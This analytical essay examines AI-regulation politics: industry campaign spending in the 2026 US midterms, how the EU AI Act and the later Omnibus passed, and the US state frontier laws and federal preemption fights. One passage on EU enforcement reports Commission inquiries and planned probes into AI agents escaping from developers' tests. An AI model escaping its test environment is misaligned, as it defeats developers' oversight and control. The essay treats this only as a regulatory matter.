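Leading the Future's 85% win rate is weak evidence of its influence. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, describes a "back the winners" strategy in which industry groups give small sums to near-certain winners, partly to earn the winners' loyalty and partly to improve the groups' own record. If 40 of the network's 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without its help, and the other eight each had a 40% chance, they would win about 41 races (85%) on average even if the money made no difference.

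Public First's lower success rate does not prove that its money was less effective either, because it backed several Republicans in a year when voters swung heavily to the Democrats. The same swing makes Graham's defeat hard to interpret. Her defeat shows that $4.8 million was not enough for her to win, but not that industry support made her lose. A fair test would compare how similar candidates with and without AI money performed relative to forecasts.

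The money is more likely to have mattered in primaries, because many voters know little about the candidates. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting Chris Gober, who won his party's nomination for a House seat, according to the Texas Tribune. But in the Illinois primaries, AI and cryptocurrency groups "spent big and lost often", according to Fortune (2026).

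Candidates may not vote as their backers hope. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails on AI.

The spending may have been aimed mostly at politicians who were not on the ballot. White told Michigan Public (*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026) that a major purpose was to send a message to anyone thinking of supporting stricter regulation. Evidence of such an effect would come from legislators who stopped sponsoring AI bills, or softened them, after the attack on Bores, not from election results. The threat has probably weakened since November, when many of the industry's larger campaign investments failed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had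 said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Opponents of a federal law still have an advantage, because they need only one of the three veto players to reject it. If each had an independent 30% chance of rejecting it, the law would fail 66% of the time. Leading the Future's spokesman made a similar point after the election when he said AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

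However, Leading the Future's main goal is for Congress to pass a national law that overrides state laws, and that requires the consent of the same three veto players. While Congress does nothing, the laws in California, New York and Illinois remain in place. Federal delay therefore benefits developers that dislike regulation only as long as the states do not regulate either.

### Developers that ask for rules

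Olson's theory works best when an industry is united, and the AI industry is divided. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for national rules, and both backed some state bills. Public First outspent Leading the Future in the midterms, even though Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that all of the money is on the side of no regulation. The split has given legislators who favour oversight some of the money and expertise that Olson would expect them to lack, although much of it comes from people with their own stake in AI.

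Executives may believe what they say about the danger. If so, they should support rules that cost their companies money and bring them nothing in return. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed, but the law mainly requires the kinds of disclosure Anthropic was already making, so supporting it required little of the company. A developer would give stronger evidence of sincerity by backing a regulator's power to delay its own product while a competitor's was on sale. Anthropic's draft bill includes a power to stop a release, but that power is too narrow to show whether the company is sincere. A company might write it that way because it believed in the danger but feared government overreach, or because it hoped nobody would ever use the power.

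A developer might instead want a single weak federal standard to replace a growing number of stronger state laws. Its support for a federal bill should then depend on whether the bill preempts those laws. If lawmakers removed preemption but kept the safety duties, a company mainly worried about danger would still support the bill, while one mainly worried about state laws would lose interest. Lobbying disclosures list subjects but not positions, so the evidence would have to come from proposed amendments, letters to committees and what companies do when a compromise is close.

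Under Stigler's theory, large developers could also use regulation to burden smaller rivals. Suppose compliance costs every company $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but about 0.03% for Anthropic at its current rate. A company that wanted this advantage would ask for low thresholds, so that the rules applied to its smaller competitors. California's fuller duties and Anthropic's federal framework both have high thresholds, which is evidence against this explanation in these two cases, although a growing company might still hesitate to cross them. Lobbying to lower the thresholds, or to restrict the freely available models that small companies build on, would support the explanation.

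These motives can coexist in one company. OpenAI called for national rules while its president was funding Leading the Future and some of its employees were protesting his donations. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle gave the classic example of mixed motives. Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws that closed bars on Sundays, the Baptists out of principle and the bootleggers because it was good for business. For the timing of an AI law, a developer's reasons for supporting a bill matter less than whether it still supports the bill after lawmakers have made it stricter.

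### Why public demand has rarely decided votes

Polls suggest that most people in the United States and Britain want AI regulated. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of American adults favoured rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. In a British survey the same year by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of people said that laws would make them more comfortable with AI. In an NBC exit poll at the 2026 midterms, reported by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of American voters thought that AI would do society more harm than good.

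Voters choose a party's AI policy together with its policies on taxes, health and immigration, so someone who wants stricter AI rules may still vote for a candidate who opposes them. Sometimes the candidates also agree on AI, as in New York's 12th district, where Democrats who cared about AI safety could vote for either Bores or Lasher. In July, Axios concluded in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) that candidates were not yet clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

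The November vote may have been different. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. But respondents can call several issues a major factor, and the poll combined AI with data centres. Data centres burden mainly the people who live near them, and Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed having one in their area. By Olson's reasoning, neighbours who fear noise and higher electricity bills are much easier to organise than a whole population that faces a small chance of catastrophe.

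A politician can therefore satisfy many angry voters by opposing a data centre without supporting any duty on the company that would use it. The details of frontier oversight, such as the computing threshold or who chooses the auditor, get far less attention. If Culpepper's finding applies to AI, the industry will lose more fights over where it can build, but its lobbyists will still have considerable influence over those details.

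## How did the European Union agree on an AI law among 27 governments?

The EU passed the AI Act even though many of its 27 member governments were coalitions, partly because the voting rules gave no single government a veto. This makes the EU the hardest case for the view that many veto players prevent early action.

Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law of this kind. Its proposal goes to the Council, where national governments vote, and to the directly elected European Parliament. Both must approve the same text. Negotiators from the three institutions usually settle that text in closed meetings called trilogues. National governments take turns holding the Council's presidency for six months, and the government that holds it negotiates on behalf of the others. Spain held the presidency in late 2023 and Belgium in early 2024.

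The Council decides by qualified majority. At least 55% of the governments, or 15 of the 27, must vote in favour, and their countries must have at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Opponents can block a law if they number at least 13, or if they number at least four and their countries have more than 35% of the population. The minimum of four prevents three large countries from blocking everyone else.

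Under this rule, a law can pass even if the most reluctant governments oppose it, because no single government has a veto. Opponents can block the law only if they represent enough countries and people. If the governments are ranked from least to most willing, the deciding government is the first that could block the law by joining all those more reluctant than itself. In the winter of 2023–24, that was Germany's government.

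### The dispute over general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by its use. Software that screened job applicants would face strict duties, for example, and a spam filter almost none. A model that could do both tasks had no obvious place in this scheme. After the release of ChatGPT, the Parliament voted in June 2023 for a version of the bill that added duties for developers of "foundation models", the large models on which other products run.

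The Spanish presidency made some progress towards a tiered system with stricter rules for more powerful models, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). But at a technical meeting on 10 November, several large countries, including France and Germany, asked the negotiators to drop this approach. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* that the Parliament's representatives walked out. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, later said that as he left the room he would have put the bill's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%" (quoted in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).

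Eight days after that meeting, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper, which Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* summarises. The three governments argued that the risks came from how people applied AI, not from the technology. They proposed that developers follow a code of conduct and publish data sheets about their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies. Companies would face penalties only after repeated breaches. Meyer (2023) pointed out in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that under this plan the act would have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

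France and Germany each had an AI developer to protect. Cédric O, a close ally of President Macron and his digital minister until 2022, co-founded France's Mistral and led its lobbying. The German government supported Aleph Alpha, which had funding from SAP and Bosch. Other European companies also lobbied against the rules, while the creative industries lobbied for them because they wanted developers to disclose their training data.

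Taylor Wessing says the three governments changed position because of pressure from their AI companies. That is plausible, but ministers who already wanted a European rival to OpenAI would have needed little persuading. The joint paper would look much the same whether it came from lobbying or from the structural power that Lindblom described.

The Parliament refused to leave foundation models out of the law. Its members objected to exempting the most powerful AI while smaller companies carried the regulatory burden, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in Euractiv. By 21 November, the Council was expected to have no qualified majority for binding rules on foundation models, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Each institution could block what the other wanted. The Commission offered a compromise that would require the makers of particularly powerful models to document them and accept official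 monitoring.

France, Germany and Italy had wanted an AI Act with only a code of conduct for models. The Parliament refused, and if it held firm, they would have to choose between an act with some binding rules for models and no act at all.

The last trilogue began on 6 December. Within 22 hours, the negotiators provisionally agreed on rules for general-purpose models, then took a break because they could not agree on how the police might use AI. They reached a full deal on 8 December after more than 37 hours of talks, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. All developers of general-purpose models would have transparency duties, and those whose models posed systemic risk would have further duties.

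The negotiators set the threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 operations of training compute. A common estimate of a model's training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, but training it on twice as much text would put it above, at about 1.2 × 10^25.

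In late 2023, outside estimates put GPT-4 above the threshold, while Mistral's released models were far smaller. The threshold probably made the deal easier to accept, because the heavier duties would fall on American companies first. France later asked the EU to reassess the threshold, perhaps because it expected Mistral to reach it.

### Who could have blocked the deal?

The deal still needed the approval of the governments' ambassadors, who were due to vote on 2 February 2024. France looked for enough allies to win changes or reject the text. Germany had 18.59% of the EU's population, France 15.16% and Italy 13.32%, according to the Council of the EU's figures for votes in 2023. Their total of 47.07% was above the 35% needed to block the deal, but they also needed a fourth country.

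Any fourth country, even Malta, would have been enough. Austria was the most likely. IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act* lists it among the countries with reservations, and Pinsent Masons' *EU member states approve final wording of AI Act* refers to reports that Austria wanted last-minute changes.

**Which groups of governments could have blocked the AI Act?**

| Governments opposed or abstaining | Share of EU population | Could they block? |
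|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 47% | No, only three countries |
| Germany, France, Italy, Austria | About 49% | Yes |
| France, Italy, Austria | About 30% | No, too few countries and people |
| France, Italy, Austria, Slovakia | About 32% | No, too few people |
| France, Italy, Austria, Spain | About 41% | Yes |

*Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2023/2827* (2023) updated the population figures for votes in 2024, but changes from one year to the next are too small to alter these answers.*

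Spain had brokered the deal, so it was unlikely to oppose it. Without Germany, France had no realistic way to block the act. Austria would also have been an awkward ally because its formal statement raised concerns about the law enforcement exceptions and the rules on remote biometric identification, whereas France wanted looser rules for models. The two could have voted down the act together without agreeing on a replacement.

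Germany's vote depended on its three-party coalition. Volker Wissing, the digital minister, opposed the deal, but the other two parties disagreed with him. His party, the Free Democrats, had won about 11% of the German vote in 2021. If the dispute had continued, Germany might well have abstained, which would have counted as a vote against. The Free Democrats could then have blocked the law for all 27 countries, provided that France, Italy and Austria also withheld their support.

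Wissing gave way on 30 January, three days before the vote. According to Mangin's *Artificial intelligence*, he said he had obtained improvements for small and medium-sized companies. The coalition's division had made an abstention possible, but it also left Wissing isolated. If his party had governed alone, Germany would probably have held out longer.

Italy then decided not to oppose the act. It had no leading AI start-up to defend, and it held the presidency of the G7, where AI was an important subject. Bertuzzi reports that the French government was divided. The economy ministry disliked the deal, but the culture ministry wanted protection for copyright holders and the interior ministry was satisfied with the exceptions for the police. A law covering only frontier models would have given the culture and interior ministries less reason to support it.

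All 27 ambassadors voted in favour, and ministers gave unanimous final approval on 21 May, as Brussels Signal's *European Council unanimously approves Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reports. Some governments may have had reservations but still voted yes, because a government that expects to lose gains little by voting no and may want goodwill later. The Commission still had to write about 20 pieces of secondary legislation, which gave France and others another chance to influence the rules.

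### What the agreement cost

The agreement depended partly on exemptions. The act does not apply to military uses or to research on AI before a product reaches the market. Developers that publish their models openly are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. This last exemption suited Mistral, which had become known for its open models.

The negotiators also left much of the detail for later. The act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code of practice sets out how they can do so. Independent experts wrote the code in consultation with developers and others, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but according to Mondaq, the EU treats a developer that signs and follows the code as complying with the act. A developer that does not sign has the same legal duties and must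 show another way that it meets them. France, Germany and Italy had asked for a code and got one, but the duties it covers are legally enforceable.

Phasing in the rules was another concession. The bans on certain uses of AI applied six months after the act entered into force. The duties on model developers applied after one year and their enforcement was due after two, while most other rules were due after two or three years. Models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Later dates make a law easier to accept because the costs arrive later, possibly under different ministers, but they also give opponents time to seek changes to it.

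### The Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a law, known as the AI Omnibus, to postpone part of the act (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Business groups had been asking for a pause. AI Central's *Becoming Ungovernable* traces the political support for one to reports by Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta, two former Italian prime ministers, who argued that heavy regulation was weakening Europe's economy. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late.

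The Omnibus mainly delays the rules for "high-risk" uses. For AI that scores borrowers or selects job applicants, the deadline moved 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, it moved a year, to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also bans AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026.

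The provisions on general-purpose AI, which cover frontier developers' models, stayed on schedule (Pearce, 2026). Before the Omnibus passed, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that postponing the high-risk rules would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over model developers. A frontier developer that sells a recruitment tool therefore has more time to make the tool comply, but the deadlines for its underlying model have not changed.

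The Omnibus gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The office now supervises AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, so OpenAI answers to it for both ChatGPT and the model behind it. For most other AI systems, enforcement depends on national authorities, which some governments have been slow to appoint.

Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published, redefining deadlines* reports that the Council gave the Omnibus its final approval on 29 June 2026. This took just over seven months from the proposal, compared with 37 months for the original act. The institutions and the number of governments were the same, so the number of veto players cannot explain the difference. The Omnibus was a much smaller law, and it had a fixed deadline because many of the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied from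 2 August, before the standards were ready.

Even so, the talks stalled for a time. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted lighter rules for industrial AI. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator, objected that moving whole sectors out would create "twelve separate compliance logics" (quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*). The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

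AI Central interprets the Council's speed as a sign that governments had come to see regulation as a burden. The deadline explains the speed at least as well, but it doesn't explain why governments chose to postpone the rules instead of speeding up work on the standards.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In addition to its recall powers, the office can demand documents from a developer and evaluate its models, and the Commission can request access to the source code for an evaluation.

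The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue annualized from the third quarter would be about $2 billion, but the Commission would use the previous year's revenue, which was lower.

The office sent its first formal requests for information before the end of August. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported them on the 26th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates them to the 29th. In one set, the office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation of their models and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

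Boursorama's *IA* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said more than 30 companies had received requests about training data and safety, but Mondaq gives that figure for the training-data requests alone. It is therefore unclear how many frontier developers had to answer questions about safety. The requests are legally binding, and a developer that gives incorrect or misleading information risks a fine.

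The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times AI agents had escaped from tests and which of these incidents had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies do not always know what their own agents are doing, which would limit the usefulness of a duty to report.

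How far the act applies to these cases is disputed. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On that reading, the office could act after an escape but might have little power over the test beforehand. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would give the office broader grounds to act.

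Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. In early December, the Commission said that it had so far sent only requests for information. It calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice". The EU has therefore used its power to demand information, but it has not yet shown that it will fine a frontier developer or withdraw a model.

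### Why the act passed

Majority voting is the explanation with the strongest evidence. France spent January 2024 looking for allies, which a government with a veto would not have needed to do. Tax laws, by contrast, need every government's consent. The Commission proposed a digital services tax on large technology companies in 2018, and a few countries, including Ireland, Sweden and Denmark, blocked it the next year. Those three have about 5% of the EU's population and could not have blocked the tax by themselves under the AI Act's voting rule.

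The Commission's permanent role as proposer also helped. It kept the bill moving while the Council's presidency changed hands every six months, and it drafted a compromise when talks broke down. But a permanent proposer and majority voting are not enough to get an AI law passed. In September 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people to sue over harm from AI. That proposal too needed only a qualified majority, yet in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw it because it saw no prospect of agreement.

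The European elections of June 2024 put pressure on the negotiators, since a new Parliament and a new Commission would follow. Ministers adopted the act about two weeks before the elections. Such a deadline helps a law pass only if most of those involved prefer it to no law. It also gives opponents a reason to stall, and France tried to postpone the ambassadors' vote. The Belgian presidency refused, partly to limit last-minute lobbying. The liability directive did not pass before the same elections, so the deadline mattered mainly because the AI Act was already close to agreement.

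Good timing may have mattered as much as the rules. The Commission had proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, so lawmakers could add a chapter on models to a bill that many governments wanted for other reasons. If the Commission had proposed it in April 2023 and the bill had taken the same 37 months to pass, the vote would have come in May 2026, when the EU was negotiating how much of its AI regulation to postpone.

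## Why have American states passed frontier AI laws before Congress?

California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier AI laws while Democrats held the governorship and both chambers of the legislature. More people can block a bill in Congress, and in the Senate it usually needs votes from both parties. But single-party control is only part of the explanation. California's governor vetoed a frontier AI bill from his own party in 2024, and most states under single-party control have passed no such law.

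### The steps to a federal law

A federal bill normally starts in a committee, whose chair decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote. In the House of Representatives, party leaders then decide whether it reaches the floor, where a simple majority can pass it. In the Senate, opponents can hold up most bills indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text and the president must sign it. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

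Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) explains whose votes matter most when a Senate bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. If senators are ranked from most to least willing to regulate AI developers, the 60th decides whether a bill to regulate them passes, because it has only 59 votes without that senator. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025 and 2026, so even a united party needed seven Democrats.

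Committees are weaker than full veto players because a majority of House members can sign a petition to take a bill away from a committee, though they rarely do. A committee is therefore more likely to delay a popular bill than to kill it.

The three states also have committees, two chambers and a governor who can veto. But an ordinary bill there needs only a simple majority in each chamber, so a minority of senators cannot block it.

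### California's veto and second attempt

Scott Wiener's first frontier bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire an outside auditor every year. To win support, Wiener dropped a planned state regulator for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred.

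The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Eight of the state's Democrats in Congress had asked him to veto the bill.

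California's governor was a separate veto player, even though he belonged to the majority party. Democrats held more than two-thirds of the seats in both chambers, enough to override him if they voted together, but the legislature has not overridden a veto for more than 40 years.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their final report, in June 2025, favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which gave Wiener a good idea of what the governor would sign. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone. It also protects whistleblowers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. It leaves out the first bill's ban on dangerous releases and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. A July 2025 draft would have required outside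 audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the final vote.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after the veto. The same governor and the same party held power both times, so the number of veto players cannot explain the different result. Wiener had moved the bill close enough to Newsom's position for him to sign it. His signature casts some doubt on his stated reason for the veto, because SB 53 also singles out developers by the size of their models. He may have minded a rough threshold less once the duties attached to it were lighter.

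SB 53 left open who should check what developers publish. Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, addressed this. SB 813, in its original form, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest. The defence in SB 813 would have given developers a reason to accept outside checks, but it could also have protected a careless company certified by a lax auditor.

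### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing dangerous models, much like the one Newsom had rejected. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it six months later, after legislative leaders had agreed to change it. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York kept a stricter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and added an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

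Illinois went further on audits with SB 315. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the state's legislature passed the bill shortly before the June 2026 federal draft. Tam explains in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that a narrower Connecticut law covers only whistleblower protection and internal channels for staff to report risks.

**What the state bills required and what they left out**

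| Bill | Outcome | Main duties | Left out or delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | No dangerous releases; ability to shut models down; annual outside audits | A new state regulator |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Publish safety framework; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Release ban, shutdown duty and outside audits |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Publish safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Release ban and larger fines |
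| Illinois SB 315 | Passed 2026 | Annual independent audits of compliance | No audits until 2028 |

The states acted sooner than Congress partly because they accepted weaker laws. In both California and New York, the final law left out the state's clearest power to keep a dangerous model off the market because the governor objected.

California's law also made later state laws easier to pass. A developer that has written a safety framework for California can publish much the same document in New York, so a second, similar law adds little work.

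### Do single-party states pass frontier laws?

At the start of 2026, one party held the governorship and the legislature in 39 states, Republicans in 23 and Democrats in 16. Only three of the 39 have a full frontier law. None of the 11 states with divided government has one, but this is weak evidence that division prevents such laws, because three states picked at random from the 50 would all be single-party states 47% of the time.

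The party in power seems to matter more. If three states were picked at random, all three would be among the 16 Democratic states only about 3% of the time. But the three states that passed these laws are also among the ten that the National Conference of State Legislatures classes as having full-time or nearly full-time legislators, and such legislatures usually have more staff to write technical bills. Three laws are too few to show which of these shared traits matters.

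Utah is a useful test because Republicans control its government and a Republican wrote its frontier bill. HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

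The White House has no formal vote on Utah's laws, so a count of the state's veto players would leave it out. The bill might have failed anyway, but the letter is evidence of an attempt to block it from outside the state. The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, still beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary, by 69.5% to 30.5%.

One party also controlled the federal government in 2025 and 2026, when Republicans held the House, the Senate and the presidency. The Senate's 60-vote rule made it harder for them to pass an AI law on their own, but they also disagreed about whether states should keep their AI laws.

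### Three attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Under special rules, the Senate can pass such bills with a simple majority instead of 60 votes. On 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the AI provision, as Broadband Breakfast reports in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

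The Senate was probably less united than that vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. But the 60-vote threshold was not the reason for the defeat, because the moratorium lacked even a simple majority. Enough Republicans opposed it to affect the outcome.

Supporters next tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. That failed too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). On 11 December 2025, President Trump then issued an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some of the broadband funding of states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". He didn't need Congress to issue the order, but only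 a court or Congress can set a state law aside.

Technology companies want preemption because, without it, a company that serves the whole country may have to follow 50 sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, though most of that sum is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI.

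These figures cover AI laws of every kind, from deepfakes to hiring, so they are weak evidence of what it costs to comply with frontier laws. Only three states have full frontier laws, and a large developer can reuse much of its work from one state in the others. The argument would be stronger if more states passed frontier laws that differed widely.

Opponents of preemption worry that Congress will replace the state laws with something weaker. In September 2026, a coalition led by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Senate leaders to set binding national standards and let states add to them. Such standards would be a "floor", which overrides only weaker state laws, whereas a "ceiling" would override stronger ones too. Illinois, for example, would keep its audits under a floor but lose them under a ceiling with no audit requirement.

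### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support an AI bill that would preempt state laws. According to the research group LawAI, he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. In June 2026 they published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

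Under the draft, companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and submit to outside audits every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In return, for three years states could not regulate how companies develop AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the wording could override all three state frontier laws.

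The draft was stricter on audits than any of those state laws. However, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that its audit and transparency duties would expire after three years, along with the freeze on state laws, unless Congress renewed them. If Congress then failed to agree, the states would regain their powers after three years of being unable to use them.

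Few of the people Obernolte and Trahan needed to convince liked the trade. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One of those leaders, Ted Lieu, had previously led a bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte. Fiefia was one of 203 state lawmakers, from 42 states, who also opposed the freeze.

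The draft also covered research, cybersecurity and education, so a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If each committee had an independent 90% chance of finishing in time, all eight would do so only 43% of the time. The drafters split up the package, and eleven bills containing most of it passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

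The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Trahan as a cosponsor. After the split, the safety bill no longer had to wait for a committee to finish considering provisions on school curricula. But it still went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where neither Obernolte nor Trahan has a leadership role, as IAPP notes in *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. They therefore could not schedule its hearing. In September, Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped for a hearing in November and a combined floor vote in December.

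### Talks in the Senate

In September, a Senate bill had the support of Republican majority leader John Thune, Cruz, and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On the 10th, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce it the following week. The talks then stalled, and the bill was not among the three serious frontier bills that Hashim and colleagues listed in early December.

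A hostile committee chair or a crowded Senate timetable cannot easily explain why Congress has not acted. Thune controls the Senate timetable, and Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, which handles most AI bills. Klobuchar could have helped to find the seven Democratic votes needed. But the House had only one week of work left before breaking for the midterm elections (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026), and Speaker Mike Johnson had said that Congress should not rush AI legislation.

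The approaching election gave Democrats another reason not to hurry, because they might soon be able to write the bill themselves.

### When does it pay to wait for a new majority?

A party that expects to win the next election compares the deal it can get now with the one it might get later. Suppose a Democrat values the June draft at 4 and a bill written by her own party at 8, where 0 is no federal law. She thinks her party has an 80% chance of winning Congress, and that a Democratic bill would then have a 50% chance of becoming law. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.2, assuming she gets nothing if her party loses. She should therefore take the June draft, unless she dislikes preemption enough to value the draft at less than 3.2.

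The estimate leaves out the harm that delay might cause. It also treats having no federal law as equally bad for everyone, although Democrats who like the state laws lose less from it than Republicans who want preemption.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. By 1 December they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These totals leave three House seats unaccounted for, which explains why an earlier count in Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) gave the Democrats 258.

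**How many Republicans would an AI bill need in the new Congress?**

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

*The figures assume that every member votes.*

From 3 January 2027 the new majority will control committees and timetables, so Republicans will have fewer places to let a bill die without a vote. In Krehbiel's model, the 60th senator's vote is decisive. If all Democrats want stricter rules than any Republican does, that senator was the 13th most willing Republican in the old Senate and will be the fourth most willing in the new one. Even if a bill passes Congress, President Trump can still refuse to sign it.

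Trump may refuse to sign a federal AI law that does not put a ceiling on state rules. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in September Trump dismissed the technology leaders who had called for a slowdown. Many Democrats, however, now reject a federal ceiling. If the president insists on one and the House refuses it, no law can pass until one of them gives way or they agree on a trade, perhaps stricter audits in exchange for a ceiling that applies only to audits.

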